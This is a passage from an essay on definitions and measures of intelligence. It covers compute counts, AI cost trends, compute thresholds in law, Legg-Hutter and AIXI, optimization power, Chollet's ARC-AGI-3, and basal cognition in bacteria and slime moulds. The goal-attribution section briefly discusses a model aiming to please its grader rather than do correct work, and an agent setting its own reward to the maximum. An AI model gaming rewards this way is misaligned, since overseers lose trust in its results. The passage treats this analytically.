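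Even as a measure of hardware, operation counts are incomplete, because a chip sits idle if memory can't supply it with numbers quickly enough. Epoch AI therefore built an index that also covers memory and communication between chips. By that measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold.

### Equal computation, unequal ability

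In 2022, DeepMind compared its earlier model Gopher with a new one, Chinchilla, trained with about the same amount of computation. Chinchilla was a quarter of the size but was trained on more than four times as much text. It scored 67.5% on a broad test of knowledge and Gopher scored 60%, though the two should have tied if computation were intelligence.

The gap has grown much larger. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question. Across the benchmarks, the price of a given score fell about 13-fold a year.

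Cheaper hardware explains only a small part of this. Roodman and Bye say that the price of AI fell six times faster than the price of computing. In compound terms, computing became about 1.5 times cheaper each year, which leaves a factor of 8 or 9 for everything else. Some of that factor comes from better algorithms and smaller models, but some comes from falling profit margins. Prices fell fastest, by 75-fold a year, just after a model first reached a given score, and Roodman and Bye suggest that companies could briefly charge a premium before competitors caught up. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* estimates the yearly fall in the computation, rather than the price, needed to reach an existing level of capability. At three of the levels it examines, the fall was smaller than the title's figure, at 16- to 26-fold.

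All such figures depend heavily on the method. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used posted prices for 3,208 models and found that the quality-adjusted price roughly halved each year (a fall of 0.73 log points). Zhu also found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because the amount of text that reasoning models used per task grew faster than the price of text fell. This partly supports the weak claim, since buyers were using the savings to run more computation. Researchers also disagree about whether inference will stay expensive. Toby Ord has argued that it creates a lasting burden, because a developer pays for training once but for inference at every use. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* responds that the cost of reaching a given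 capability falls fast enough for the burden to be temporary.

Even Zhu's much slower rate is a problem for the strong claim, because hardware that performs the same number of operations can now do far more than it could two years ago. A defender could switch to effective compute, which counts a twofold gain in algorithmic efficiency as twice the computation. This measure is useful for tracking progress, but it can't support the claim. Researchers measure efficiency gains by performance, so better performance would mean more effective compute by definition.

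### A table, a loop and a rock

Counting operations gives sensible results for the simplest test cases. A thermostat makes one comparison at a time, and *E. coli* does a little more. The giant lookup table is a harder case because it would answer like an expert with less computation than a pocket calculator uses. If its 10^80 entries are in alphabetical order, a search that halves the remaining entries at each step finds the right one in at most 266 comparisons.

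The philosopher Ned Block made this kind of machine famous in 1981. His version stores every hour-long typed conversation in which one side's replies are sensible. When the tester types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. Block thought it obvious that the machine has no intelligence, and he used it to defend psychologism, which *Psychologism and Behaviorism* defines as the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could behave identically in every possible situation and only one of them be intelligent. Hanoch Ben-Yami disputes the argument in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agreeing that the machine lacks intelligence but attributing this to its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. That is difficult to reconcile with Block's stipulation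 that its replies are just like an intelligent person's.

The strong claim leads to Block's conclusion that the table isn't intelligent, but for a bad reason. A brilliant program that solved a problem in 266 steps would score as low as the table, and a clumsy program that took a billion would score higher. Block cared about the kind of processing, which a count of operations doesn't measure.

Conversely, a system can do a great deal of computation without being intelligent. Suppose a supercomputer performs 10^18 operations per second, repeatedly adding one to a counter and then resetting it. It does a thousand times as much computation as a brain on Carlsmith's middle estimate, but achieves nothing. If the machine counted as intelligent because of what it could do with a better program, a computer with no software at all would be as intelligent as the same computer running the best model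 in the world.

The strong claim also requires there to be a fact about how much computation is going on, and two philosophers have denied that there is one. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary object carries out every finite computation. A rock's atoms move constantly, so it is in a different physical state at each moment. If a program goes through the states A, B, A, we can label the rock's first state "A", its second "B" and its third "A", and on Putnam's argument the rock has then run the program. John Searle argued similarly that some pattern of moving molecules in the wall behind him matched the structure of WordStar, a word processor. If they are right, a hurricane runs a chess program, and an object's computational power depends on how an observer labels its states.

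David Chalmers replied in 1996 that the labels cover only what the rock happened to do. A computer running a program would also have gone to the right next state if it had started from a different one or received a different input. He found this requirement too weak on its own, because a rock with a clock and a dial attached could meet it for programs without input. So he added that separate parts of the computation must correspond to separate parts of the object, and that those parts must affect one another as the program specifies. A laptop meets this condition for its word processor, and a rock almost certainly does not. Chalmers's reply makes computation objective enough to measure. But the laptop meets the condition because of how its states are organised, and a version of the strong claim that included organisation would no longer be about quantity.

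### Agüera y Arcas: computation that predicts

In *What Is Intelligence?* (Antikythera, 2025), Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who leads a research group at Google, argues that the organisation must be computational and that intelligence uses computation to predict. He defines intelligence as "the ability to model, predict, and influence one's future", and life as a computational state of matter that evolution has selected for its ability to persist by constructing itself. In his view, every organism is intelligent to some degree because it has to predict well enough to survive.

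The claim that life computes goes back to John von Neumann. In the 1940s he worked out how a machine could reproduce by following instructions to build a new machine and then copying the instructions into it. Living cells also both follow and copy the instructions in their DNA. *Is Life a Form of Computation?* describes a program that reproduced this way on a screen in 1994. Harvard Gazette's *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial* (2025) describes an experiment at Google in which Agüera y Arcas let strings of random bytes interact as programs in a language of only eight instructions. After a few million interactions, programs that copied themselves appeared, and they grew more complex. This shows that self-copying can arise from random code when the rules of the system already allow computation. It is weaker evidence about intelligence, because a program can copy itself without predicting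 anything.

Agüera y Arcas's definition handles the hard cases better than a count of operations does. It includes *E. coli* and excludes both the useless loop and the hurricane, since a hurricane has no model of its future. It is less clear about AI. He says intelligence needs life, but also that large AI models really are intelligent, although they don't build or repair themselves. He sees intelligence as a property of networks, so he could answer that the models belong to a larger living system that includes people. He also says he did not design his definitions to settle particular cases such as chatbots. The definition has no scale, which is a bigger limitation for questions about superintelligence. A system could predict its future better than a human does by predicting further ahead, more accurately, or about more things.

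### Problems that more computation can't solve

For some problems, the number of possible solutions grows so quickly with the problem's size that faster hardware barely helps. Suppose a puzzle consists of n yes-or-no choices, and the only method is to try all 2^n combinations. A computer that checks 10^18 combinations per second can finish a puzzle with 84 choices within a year. A computer a million times faster can manage 104 choices, only 20 more.

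Keith Adams, who worked at Facebook's AI laboratory from its start in 2013, builds an argument about AI risk on this fact. In Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, he says that no theorem in mathematics or computer science is about "intelligence", so arguments about superintelligence rest on intuitions about what "smart" means. Hardness, however, has an exact meaning. Computer scientists call a problem NP-complete if a proposed answer is quick to check and a fast method for solving the problem would give a fast method for every other problem whose answers are quick to check. One example is finding true-or-false values for the variables in a logical formula that make the formula true. Nobody knows a fast method for any NP-complete problem, and nearly all experts believe that none exists, though this is unproven. Adams concludes that hard problems limit every intelligence,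 and that engineers could use them to build deliberate barriers, as cryptographers do. He also thinks that anyone proposing extreme measures, such as a ban on AI research, should first have a theory as rigorous as the theory of hardness.

Adams is right that a superintelligence would not be all-powerful, and that writers on AI risk should say which problems they expect it to solve. But his conclusion about safety doesn't follow, because hardness is about solving a problem's worst cases exactly. Finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities is a standard hard problem, and trying every route becomes hopeless at around 30 cities. Yet in 2006 mathematicians found a tour of 85,900 points and proved it was the shortest, using methods that rule out huge numbers of routes at once. People fear that a superintelligence would have this kind of advantage, which comes from cleverness rather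 than brute force.

A dangerous system also would not need to solve anything provably hard. Thieves get past strong encryption by tricking someone into revealing a password. People have built nuclear weapons, defrauded banks and overthrown governments with brains that face the same limits, and a machine would only have to be better at such things than the people trying to stop it. The probability that AI will kill most people concerns a well-defined event, even if "intelligence" is not well defined, so estimating it is not a "type error", as Adams claims, though the estimate may still be poor. Governments regulate aircraft and dangerous pathogens without a theory as exact as complexity theory, so it would be odd to apply Adams's standard of proof only to AI.

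### Computation in the law

European Union lawmakers adopted a version of the weak claim in the AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce any society-wide risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Ten thousand H100s running at 40% of their full speed would reach the threshold in about a month, while a brain computing at Carlsmith's middle estimate would take around 300 years.

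Regulators like the measure for practical reasons. A developer can estimate the figure before training begins, but can test the model's abilities only afterwards. The figure doesn't depend on anyone's choice of benchmark, and a high threshold exempts universities and small companies, which can't afford such large training runs. Computation also predicts ability fairly well among models built at the same time by similar methods.

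Training computation predicts capability much less well across years. If the computation needed for a given capability falls 16-fold a year, matching a model trained with 10^25 FLOP takes only 6 × 10^23 FLOP a year later, well below the threshold. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the most advanced models by a year or less. A fixed threshold can still catch each new generation of the largest models, where new dangers are likely to appear first, but it will miss later, smaller models with the same dangerous skill. It also ignores the computation users apply at inference, which can make a model considerably more capable after training ends.

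The AI Act allows for some of this. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below it on other grounds, including benchmark results and the number of users. The Commission can also change the threshold itself. The duties took effect in August 2025, and the Act gave the Commission power to enforce them from August 2026.

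The United States has no equivalent federal threshold. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California uses the same figure in a law that took effect in January 2026. The law counts computation from later fine-tuning as well as from the original training run, and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

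## Intelligence as success at reaching goals

Many of the definitions that Legg and Hutter collected judge a system by what it achieves, which is more natural than counting the operations it performs. A bacterium, a person and a program can all succeed or fail at something, but someone has to decide what counts as success and how much each success is worth.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

Informally, Legg and Hutter call an agent intelligent to the extent that it can reach its goals in many different settings. To formalize this, they model the agent and its environment as taking turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins each round, and the agent gets a reward for correctly guessing how many will land heads. Guessing "one" every time is the best policy if the coins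 are fair, but if they are biased, a good agent learns this after some rounds and changes its guess.

Legg and Hutter allow any environment that a computer could simulate, as long as the total reward available in it never exceeds 1. An agent's intelligence is then:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

Here π is the agent and Υ (upsilon) is its score. E is the set of allowed environments. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

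The environments must be weighted, because infinitely many of them can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already reward this preference. Nearly everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial fits the same numbers and gives 58.

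Suppose there were only two environments, with complexities of 3 and 5 bits and therefore weights of 1/8 and 1/32. Agent A performs perfectly in the first and very poorly in the second, while agent B is mediocre in the first and perfect in the second.

| | Reward in environment 1 | Reward in environment 2 | Score if K is 3 and 5 | Score if K is 5 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.031 |
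| Agent B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.094 | 0.141 |

With the first pair of complexities, A is more intelligent. If we swap the complexities, B is, although neither agent has changed.

The formula ranks simple programs sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores poorly. So does Deep Blue, because it can only play chess, and chess takes a fairly long program to describe. Legg and Hutter place it below a crude learner that only keeps a table of which action brought the most reward after each observation. They deliberately leave efficiency out of the score. They argue that a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a person would be as intelligent as a person, and no more intelligent for having a smaller brain. Other researchers have since adjusted the score for energy use.

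AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter described in 2000, gets the highest possible score. It starts by treating every computable environment as possible, with simpler ones more probable. After each observation it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, then picks the action with the highest expected future reward. Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can compute K for every environment. Genewein and colleagues nevertheless use it as the far end of a continuum on which they place human-level AI and superintelligence. They note that AIXI is best only on average, and that a specialised program may beat it on a particular set of tests.

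### Which environments are simple?

The length of a program depends on the language. A program for chess is very short in a language with a built-in command for chess. Legg and Hutter therefore have to fix a "reference machine", an idealised computer on which all the programs run. Any such machine can simulate any other using an interpreter program of fixed length, so changing machines changes K by at most a constant. But a constant of ten bits can change a weight about a thousandfold, and in the example above two bits were enough to reverse the ranking.

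The constant does little harm in pure prediction, because a predictor with an awkward reference machine makes only a limited number of extra mistakes. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that an agent that acts may never recover. The proof uses a reference machine on which one strange world has a very short program. In that world, any departure from a fixed habit, such as doing nothing, brings zero reward forever. An AIXI built on this machine initially gives that world nearly all of the probability, so it keeps to the habit. While it does, it observes exactly what it would in an ordinary world, so the evidence never lowers that probability. It breaks the habit only if it expects almost no reward from keeping to it.

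If the habit is bad, this AIXI scores close to the minimum when an ordinary machine sets the weights. Leike and Hutter can also choose the machine that sets the weights so that almost any program, even one that does nothing, scores as close as they like to the maximum. They call the measure "entirely subjective". Making the agent explore more helps it escape bad beliefs, but it then has to try actions that it expects to be very harmful or dangerous.

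Leike and Hutter consider these rigged machines unnatural, and perhaps nobody would choose one. But it is hard to define a natural machine. We could require a short interpreter on some standard machine, but then we have to choose the standard. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to find the natural machines by asking how easily each one imitates the others, but the calculation had no stable answer. In 2007 Legg and Hutter expected the choice among simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents. They may be right, but nobody has proved it.

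Leike and Hutter also showed that we can't avoid weights by ranking one agent above another only when it does at least as well in every environment. For any agent, there is a computable environment that rewards exactly the choices that agent makes and punishes its rival's. So over all computable environments, no agent is better than another in this sense. To say that one agent is more intelligent than another, we have to say which environments we care about.

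Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, argues that the reference machine is one instance of a general mistake he calls computational dualism, which is treating software as a mind separate from the hardware that interprets it. What a program does depends on the hardware it runs on, so he considers claims about how well a superintelligent program would perform subjective. He proposes describing agent and environment as parts of one system, and preferring the "weakest" policy that fits the examples, the one that rules out the fewest other possibilities. From this he derives an upper bound on intelligence and concludes that AGI will be safer and more limited than theorists have supposed.

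The conclusion about safety doesn't follow. Every real AI system runs on particular hardware, and people can test the combination. Bennett's bound also depends on his choice to treat all tasks as equally likely. And since he says that no system we could build will reach the bound, we can't use it to work out how far above human ability a real system could get.

### Optimization power

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, proposed a measure that needs no reference machine. *Measuring Optimization Power* starts by ranking outcomes according to the agent's preferences. We then count the outcomes at least as good as the one the agent achieved, divide by the total, and express the result in bits. Suppose there are 1,048,576 equally likely outcomes, and 1,024 of them are at least as good as the one the agent achieved. A random draw would do as well once in 1,024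 tries on average, and since 1,024 is 2^10, the agent has exerted 10 bits of optimization power.

Luck or brute force can produce a small number of bits. Someone who draws 1,024 outcomes at random and keeps the best will get about 10 bits. But each further bit doubles the number of draws, and 100 bits would take about 10^30 draws, so a process that reliably achieves 100 bits must be using a cleverer method than random search. The measure does not include effort. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* pointed out that a program can now play perfect checkers as mechanically as water runs downhill, and argued that on Yudkowsky's account checkers should then require no optimization power. Under Yudkowsky's formula, the program's score is not reduced for playing mechanically, because the formula measures only how small a target the program hits.

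The number of bits also depends on what would have happened otherwise. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a review of several such proposals, assumes a set of preferences and a "default" distribution of outcomes. If a doctor treats a cold that 98% of patients would get over without treatment, recovery counts as 0.03 bits. If only one patient in 1,024 would have survived without treatment, it counts as 10 bits.

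The choice of ranking causes more trouble. A stone rolls down a hill and stops at one of 1,048,576 equally likely spots. If we rank that spot first, the stone counts as exerting 20 bits of optimization power, the most possible. To rule this out, we need to use the agent's earlier behaviour to fix the ranking before seeing the result, and then check whether the result ranks high. Yudkowsky intended the idea to work this way, as a prediction. If he knows what a powerful intelligence prefers, he expects the outcome to rank high in its preferences.

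In 2020, the AI safety researcher Alex Flint proposed identifying a system's target from its physical behaviour. He defines an optimizing system as a process that moves predictably towards a small set of arrangements from a wide range of starting points, and keeps doing so when disturbed. A building crew with its tools and timber qualifies, because the crew will rebuild a wall that a storm knocks down. Cream mixing into coffee does not qualify, because there are far too many mixed arrangements to form a small target. Flint's definition doesn't require a boundary between the agent and its surroundings, which is useful for organisms and for software spread over many computers.

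Critics replied that physicists already call such a target an attractor, and that attractors are everywhere. A marble in a bowl, for example, settles at the bottom wherever we release it. The definition also seems to leave out a program that works out the best answer in one step, since it doesn't move gradually towards a target. Flint was defining optimization rather than intelligence, so the marble doesn't refute his account. But it does show that reaching a target reliably is not enough for intelligence, and the marble most obviously lacks any ability to pursue a new target.

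### Chollet: how quickly a system learns

In 2019 François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, defined intelligence entirely in terms of that ability. He called it "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks, taking into account priors (what the system knew at the start), experience (how much practice it had) and generalisation difficulty (how far the new situations differ from the practised ones). Roughly, a system's score rises with the skill it reaches and the generalisation difficulty, and falls with its priors and experience. If two people start chess with the same knowledge and reach the same standard, one after 100 games and the other after 10,000, the one who needed 100 games is more intelligent by this definition.

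Chollet does not measure intelligence by skill alone, because developers can give a program skill at a particular task. They can write their own knowledge of chess into the software, or let it play millions of games. Either way, the program becomes good at chess, but its skill is weak evidence of how it would cope with a different game.

In the same year Chollet published a test, now called ARC-AGI-1, designed to resist this. The test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, describes how developers could still use training to raise a model's skill on such puzzles. The model invents similar puzzles, solves them, checks its answers and trains on the solutions. The developer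 repeats this until the model has seen millions of puzzles. The foundation believes that something like this happened, whether or not anyone intended it. For example, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly took the number 3 to mean green and 6 to mean magenta, although its instructions never mentioned the colour code.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours, and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or what counts as winning, so the player has to experiment. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones. The score depends on how many actions a player needs to finish a level, compared with how many people need when they first play the game. Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so thinking between moves doesn't lower a model's score. A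 system that tries everything will score lower than one that quickly works out the rules, because it uses more actions.

In March 2026 the most advanced models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, while people could solve every game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model had reached 99.9% by September. At its highest reasoning setting, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had tested some 500 members of the public to set the human baseline. It had expected people to remain more efficient with actions even after models learned to finish the games, but that prediction failed after about six months.

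The 99.9% score came from a set-up that kept the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condensed it when it grew too long. In the foundation's standard set-up, the model could carry forward only its own notes, which recorded where objects were and which moves to make next in a compact notation it invented. Its best score there was 62.7%. Much of the gap is therefore due to memory, which GPT-5 also lacked on Hendrycks and colleagues' test.

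Under Chollet's full definition, the result is harder to interpret than the score suggests. Counting actions measures only experience within the game. It omits what the model learned in training, which may have included many other games and which the definition would count against the model's score. People also have prior knowledge, from evolution and from years of handling objects, and nobody knows how to measure it on the same scale as the model's. The score also excludes the cost of running the model, which was between $17,000 and $50,000 for a full run, while a human player cost the foundation about $13 for each game attempted.

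Whether a system's ability came from training or from an elegant design matters less for judging danger, because a system that can master unfamiliar software in a few moves is dangerous or useful either way. The better reason for caution is that the games are small, completely predictable and have a definite end, unlike most of the world. ARC Prize also gives this reason, and does not claim that the model is AGI.

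### No learner is best at everything

Suppose a program sees the first two digits of a three-digit string of 0s and 1s and has to predict the third. If all eight strings are equally likely, every method is right exactly half the time, so "repeat the last digit" does no better than "never repeat the last digit". In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready proved a general version of this for search methods, called the No Free Lunch theorem. Every method performs equally well when averaged over all possible problems with equal weight.

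Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem to argue against the idea of general intelligence. They argue that a system has limited energy, and if it spreads that energy over infinitely many tasks, each gets practically none. A system that specializes in a few tasks will therefore do better at them. They cite AlphaFold, the program that predicts the shapes of proteins, and doubt that a machine also designed to do laundry would have matched it. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, similarly argues that calling a system "general" has no meaning until we specify the tasks, how often each comes up, and the resources allowed.

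Legg and Hutter had already answered that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure, because they don't weight all environments equally. The real world is full of regularities, and a learner that expects them will beat one that doesn't. This is a good reply, but it works only for someone willing to defend a particular weighting of environments. Hibbard (2008) proved a No Free Lunch result for a version of the measure that uses machines with finite memory. He showed separately that the original measure can't be unbiased without some constraint on the reference machine.

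That choice is easy to defend in an argument about superintelligence, because people want to know how a machine would do at science, business, persuasion, computer security and war, not at predicting random strings. Under the theorem, one system can beat people at all of these if it does worse on problems that nobody will ever meet. Human brains are already better at the problems people meet than at those they don't. The energy argument doesn't rule out such a system either, because a larger system can use more energy on each of a thousand tasks than a smaller one uses on its only task. Tasks also share structure, and Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several together can help when they do.

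Their own proposal is "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can learn to outdo people at any task people can do, and to do useful tasks they can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns. This is a clearer target than "general intelligence", but such a system would be just as worrying, because it could quickly learn to outdo people at the skills they would need to control it.

### When does a system have a goal?

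All of this assumes that we can tell what a system is aiming at. Legg and Hutter avoid the question by supplying the goal from outside, as a reward. They acknowledge that, as in experiments on animals, a low score may mean either that the agent couldn't do the task or that it never worked out what the task was. A very capable agent could also score low because it ignored the reward and pursued something else, so the kind of system that people worried about AI have in mind could get the lowest scores.

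The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a way to attribute goals to a system without looking for them inside it. We can predict what a system will do by using the laws of physics, by knowing how it was designed to work, or by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Dennett called the third method the intentional stance. On his view, a system has beliefs and desires if we can predict its behaviour reliably and well by taking the intentional stance.

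Dennett accepted that this applies, in a minimal way, to a thermostat, which "believes" the room is too cold and "wants" it warmer. An obvious objection is that it would then apply to anything. Dennett's own example was a lectern that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. He answered that describing the lectern this way predicts nothing we didn't already know. Assuming that a chess program wants to win, however, lets us predict good moves that we could never work out from the circuits. The thermostat falls in between. Describing it as having wishes fits its behaviour, but anyone who has seen the wiring doesn't need that description.

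Even where the intentional stance works, we may not be able to tell which goal a system has. "It keeps the room at 20 degrees" and "it keeps the sensor at 20 degrees" usually predict the same behaviour from a thermostat. But if someone holds a candle under the sensor, the thermostat will let the room freeze, which shows that the second description was right. The second step of the argument for AI risk, that systems may pursue goals their developers didn't intend, relies on the same ambiguity. A developer who rewards a model for work that looks correct to a grader can't tell from good results alone whether the model aims at correct work or at pleasing the grader. In an extreme case, which Legg and Hutter compare to taking drugs, an agent with full control of its own reward could set it to the maximum for ever.

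### The six test cases

| | Legg and Hutter: reward across environments | Flint: steering to a small target | Chollet: learning new skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Very low | Yes, one temperature | None |
| Hurricane | Undefined until someone names its senses and actions | Partly, since it regains its shape | None |
| *E. coli* | Low | Yes, towards food | Very little |
| Slime mould | Low | Yes, towards food | Disputed |
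| Lookup table | High wherever it has entries | Yes, through its answers | None |
| Language-model agent | High, across many tasks | Yes | Yes, in unfamiliar games |

Under these definitions, the thermostat rightly ranks near the bottom but is not excluded. The hurricane is a harder case. Its spiral recovers from small disturbances, so it qualifies to some degree under Flint's account. We can exclude it by also requiring the system to be an agent, because an agent must sense its surroundings and a hurricane does not.

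Chollet's definition differs from the others in how it treats *E. coli* and the lookup table. The bacterium finds food from almost any starting point, but it inherited nearly all of that skill, so he would credit the intelligence, if any, to evolution. Legg and Hutter say they don't care whether a successful agent is an absurdly large table. Chollet has reason to give the table no credit, because it contains every answer from the start and learns none. Of the definitions so far, only his explains why the table seems unintelligent without appealing to how much computation it does.

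A forecaster should use the first column to judge what the language-model agent could do tomorrow with the skills it has, and the last column to judge what it could do in a situation its developers never trained it for, including one they failed to imagine.

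## Intelligence in organisms without brains

Under Chollet's definition, evolution deserves most of the credit for a bacterium's skill at finding food, though many biologists would give the bacterium some of it. Organisms with nervous systems are a recent minority, and other organisms also have to find food and avoid danger in a changing world. *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of research on the slime mould *Physarum*, calls it strange to reserve the word "cognition" for that minority.

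### Definitions that don't mention neurons

In 1974 David Stenhouse, writing about animals, defined intelligence as "adaptively variable behavior within the lifetime of the individual". Behaviour is adaptive if it raises an organism's chance of survival. Stenhouse was contrasting intelligence with instinct, which researchers then tended to see as inherited and rigid. In *Plant Studies May Lead Us to Rethink the Concept of Behavior*, Cvrčková, Žárský and Markoš (2016) report that biologists widely accept his definition, but point out that it depends on what counts as behaviour.

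The Edinburgh plant scientist Anthony Trewavas counts growth as behaviour. His *Aspects of plant intelligence (ii)* (2026) describes knotweed seedlings that grew far more root and much less shoot in dry soil, and broader leaves in shade. The knotweed grows towards water where a thirsty animal would walk to a river. The comparison is fair, but it makes the definition very broad. A suntan would also fit, since it is adaptive and varies within a lifetime, but few people would call it intelligent.

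The philosopher Pamela Lyon starts from biology and works up to humans, rather than starting from humans and looking for similarities in other creatures. An organism has cognition in this approach, according to *Cognition as Morphological/Morphogenetic Embodied Computation In Vivo*, if it registers information, remembers important experiences and acts to improve its chances of survival. A single cell can do all of this. Researchers now call the field basal cognition, and *Counting with Cilia* describes its subject as how organisms tracked and responded to their surroundings before nervous systems evolved. "Cognition" here is a broader term than "intelligence", so showing that a cell has cognition doesn't settle whether it has intelligence.

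*Mind Everywhere* (Levin and Resnik, 2026) borrows its definition from the psychologist William James, for whom intelligence meant being able to reach the same goal in more than one way. James illustrated this in 1890 by comparing iron filings with Romeo. Filings drawn toward a magnet will press forever against a card placed in between, but Romeo will climb over a wall or find another way round it to reach Juliet.

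Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, finds the same flexibility in how bodies grow. About ten cells normally join in a ring to form the wall of a newt's kidney tubule. When researchers make the cells much larger, a single cell bends around itself to form a tubule of the same diameter. To call a system intelligent, Levin and Resnik require at least persistence (it keeps working towards a goal despite difficulties) and plasticity (it can reach the goal from different starting points, and someone can change the goal). A thermostat meets this minimum, but a lump of granite does not. More intelligent systems also have some further abilities, such as learning, planning and finding methods they have never used before.

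*The Computational Boundary of a "Self"* (Levin, 2019) proposed the "cognitive light cone" as a way to compare such different systems. The cone is the region of space and time containing the events that a system can measure and tries to control. A tick has little memory and responds only to what is next to it. A dog remembers a good deal but can't be made to care about what will happen in two weeks. People plan decades ahead, and some worry about the death of the sun. Levin sets no upper limit, so a superintelligence could have a larger cone than any human.

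The cone measures the size of a system's goals, but not how well the system achieves them. For example, the automatic controllers that keep the frequency of Europe's electricity grid steady respond to disturbances thousands of kilometres away. Their goals cover a far wider area than a dog's, although each controller is barely more intelligent than a thermostat.

Levin has drawn testable predictions from the idea. He describes cancer as a shrinking of the cone, in which cells lose electrical contact with their neighbours and maintain only themselves rather than the organ. If that is right, changing the voltage of cells should be able to cause or prevent cancer without changing their genes. In the experiments he cites, changing the voltage of certain cells made pigment cells in genetically normal tadpoles spread like a melanoma, and the opposite change stopped human cancer genes from producing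 their usual tumours. Someone could have predicted both results from the chemistry of cell signalling without calling cells intelligent. Levin and Resnik reply that thinking about cells in terms of goals leads researchers to such experiments, whereas the chemical explanation tends to come afterwards.

### How *E. coli* finds food

*E. coli* detects changes in the concentration of food over time, not differences in concentration between its two ends. It swims straight for about a second, tumbles for about a tenth of a second, then sets off in a new, random direction. *Importance of Multiple Methylation Sites in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis* describes the main parts of the mechanism behind this behavior.

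1. Food molecules bind to receptors on the cell's surface.
2. The receptors change shape and make an enzyme called CheA less active.
3. CheA normally attaches phosphate to a protein called CheY, and CheY with phosphate makes the cell tumble. When CheA is less active, the cell tumbles less often and keeps going in the same direction.
4. Another enzyme, CheR, slowly adds small chemical tags called methyl groups to the receptors. These make CheA more active again. If the concentration of food falls, the enzyme CheB removes them.

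The methyl groups are the bacterium's memory. Their number changes slowly, so it reflects the concentration a few seconds ago, and the bacterium tumbles less often when the present concentration is higher than that. If the concentration doubles and then stays constant, the bacterium makes longer runs at first, but it tumbles about as often as before once the number of methyl groups has adjusted. Because the concentration rises as the bacterium approaches food, runs towards food last longer than runs away from it, and the bacterium drifts towards the food without choosing a direction.

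This is real memory, though it holds only one quantity for a few seconds. Levin says it lets the bacterium anticipate as well as react. In a sense it does, because continuing to swim when conditions improve helps the cell only if they are likely to keep improving. But this behaviour is a product of evolution, and nothing in the cell represents a future concentration. We can explain the behaviour equally well as a reaction to a rate of change.

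*E. coli* also has a goal in the sense used here. Like the thermostat with a candle under its sensor, the bacterium controls what its receptors detect, which isn't always food. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler reported that the bacteria swim even towards chemicals that resemble food but that they can't use.

### How a slime mould solves a maze

In 2000 Toshiyuki Nakagaki and colleagues let the slime mould *Physarum* spread through a small maze until it filled every passage, then put food at two points. It withdrew from the dead ends and longer routes, leaving a thick tube between the two pieces of food along the shortest route or one nearly as short. In 2010 Atsushi Tero, Nakagaki and colleagues laid out food in the pattern of the towns around Tokyo and put a slime mould at Tokyo's position. It grew a network of tubes comparable to the region's railways in total length, in how directly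 it connected the towns, and in how well it would stay connected if a link broke.

This happens as the slime mould pumps fluid back and forth through its tubes. Tubes that carry a lot of fluid get wider, which lets them carry more, and tubes that carry little shrink and disappear. Fluid flows more easily through a short tube than through a long one of the same width, so short routes remain. No part of the organism needs a map. Tero's group put the rule for how tubes widen and shrink into a computer model and got similar networks.

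The slime mould already filled the maze and only had to select which parts to keep, so the result is less like a rat learning a maze than it first seems. The organism still solves a problem when it finds an efficient network this way, and it can do so for arrangements of food that none of its ancestors met. The width of each tube also serves as a memory of how much fluid has passed through it.

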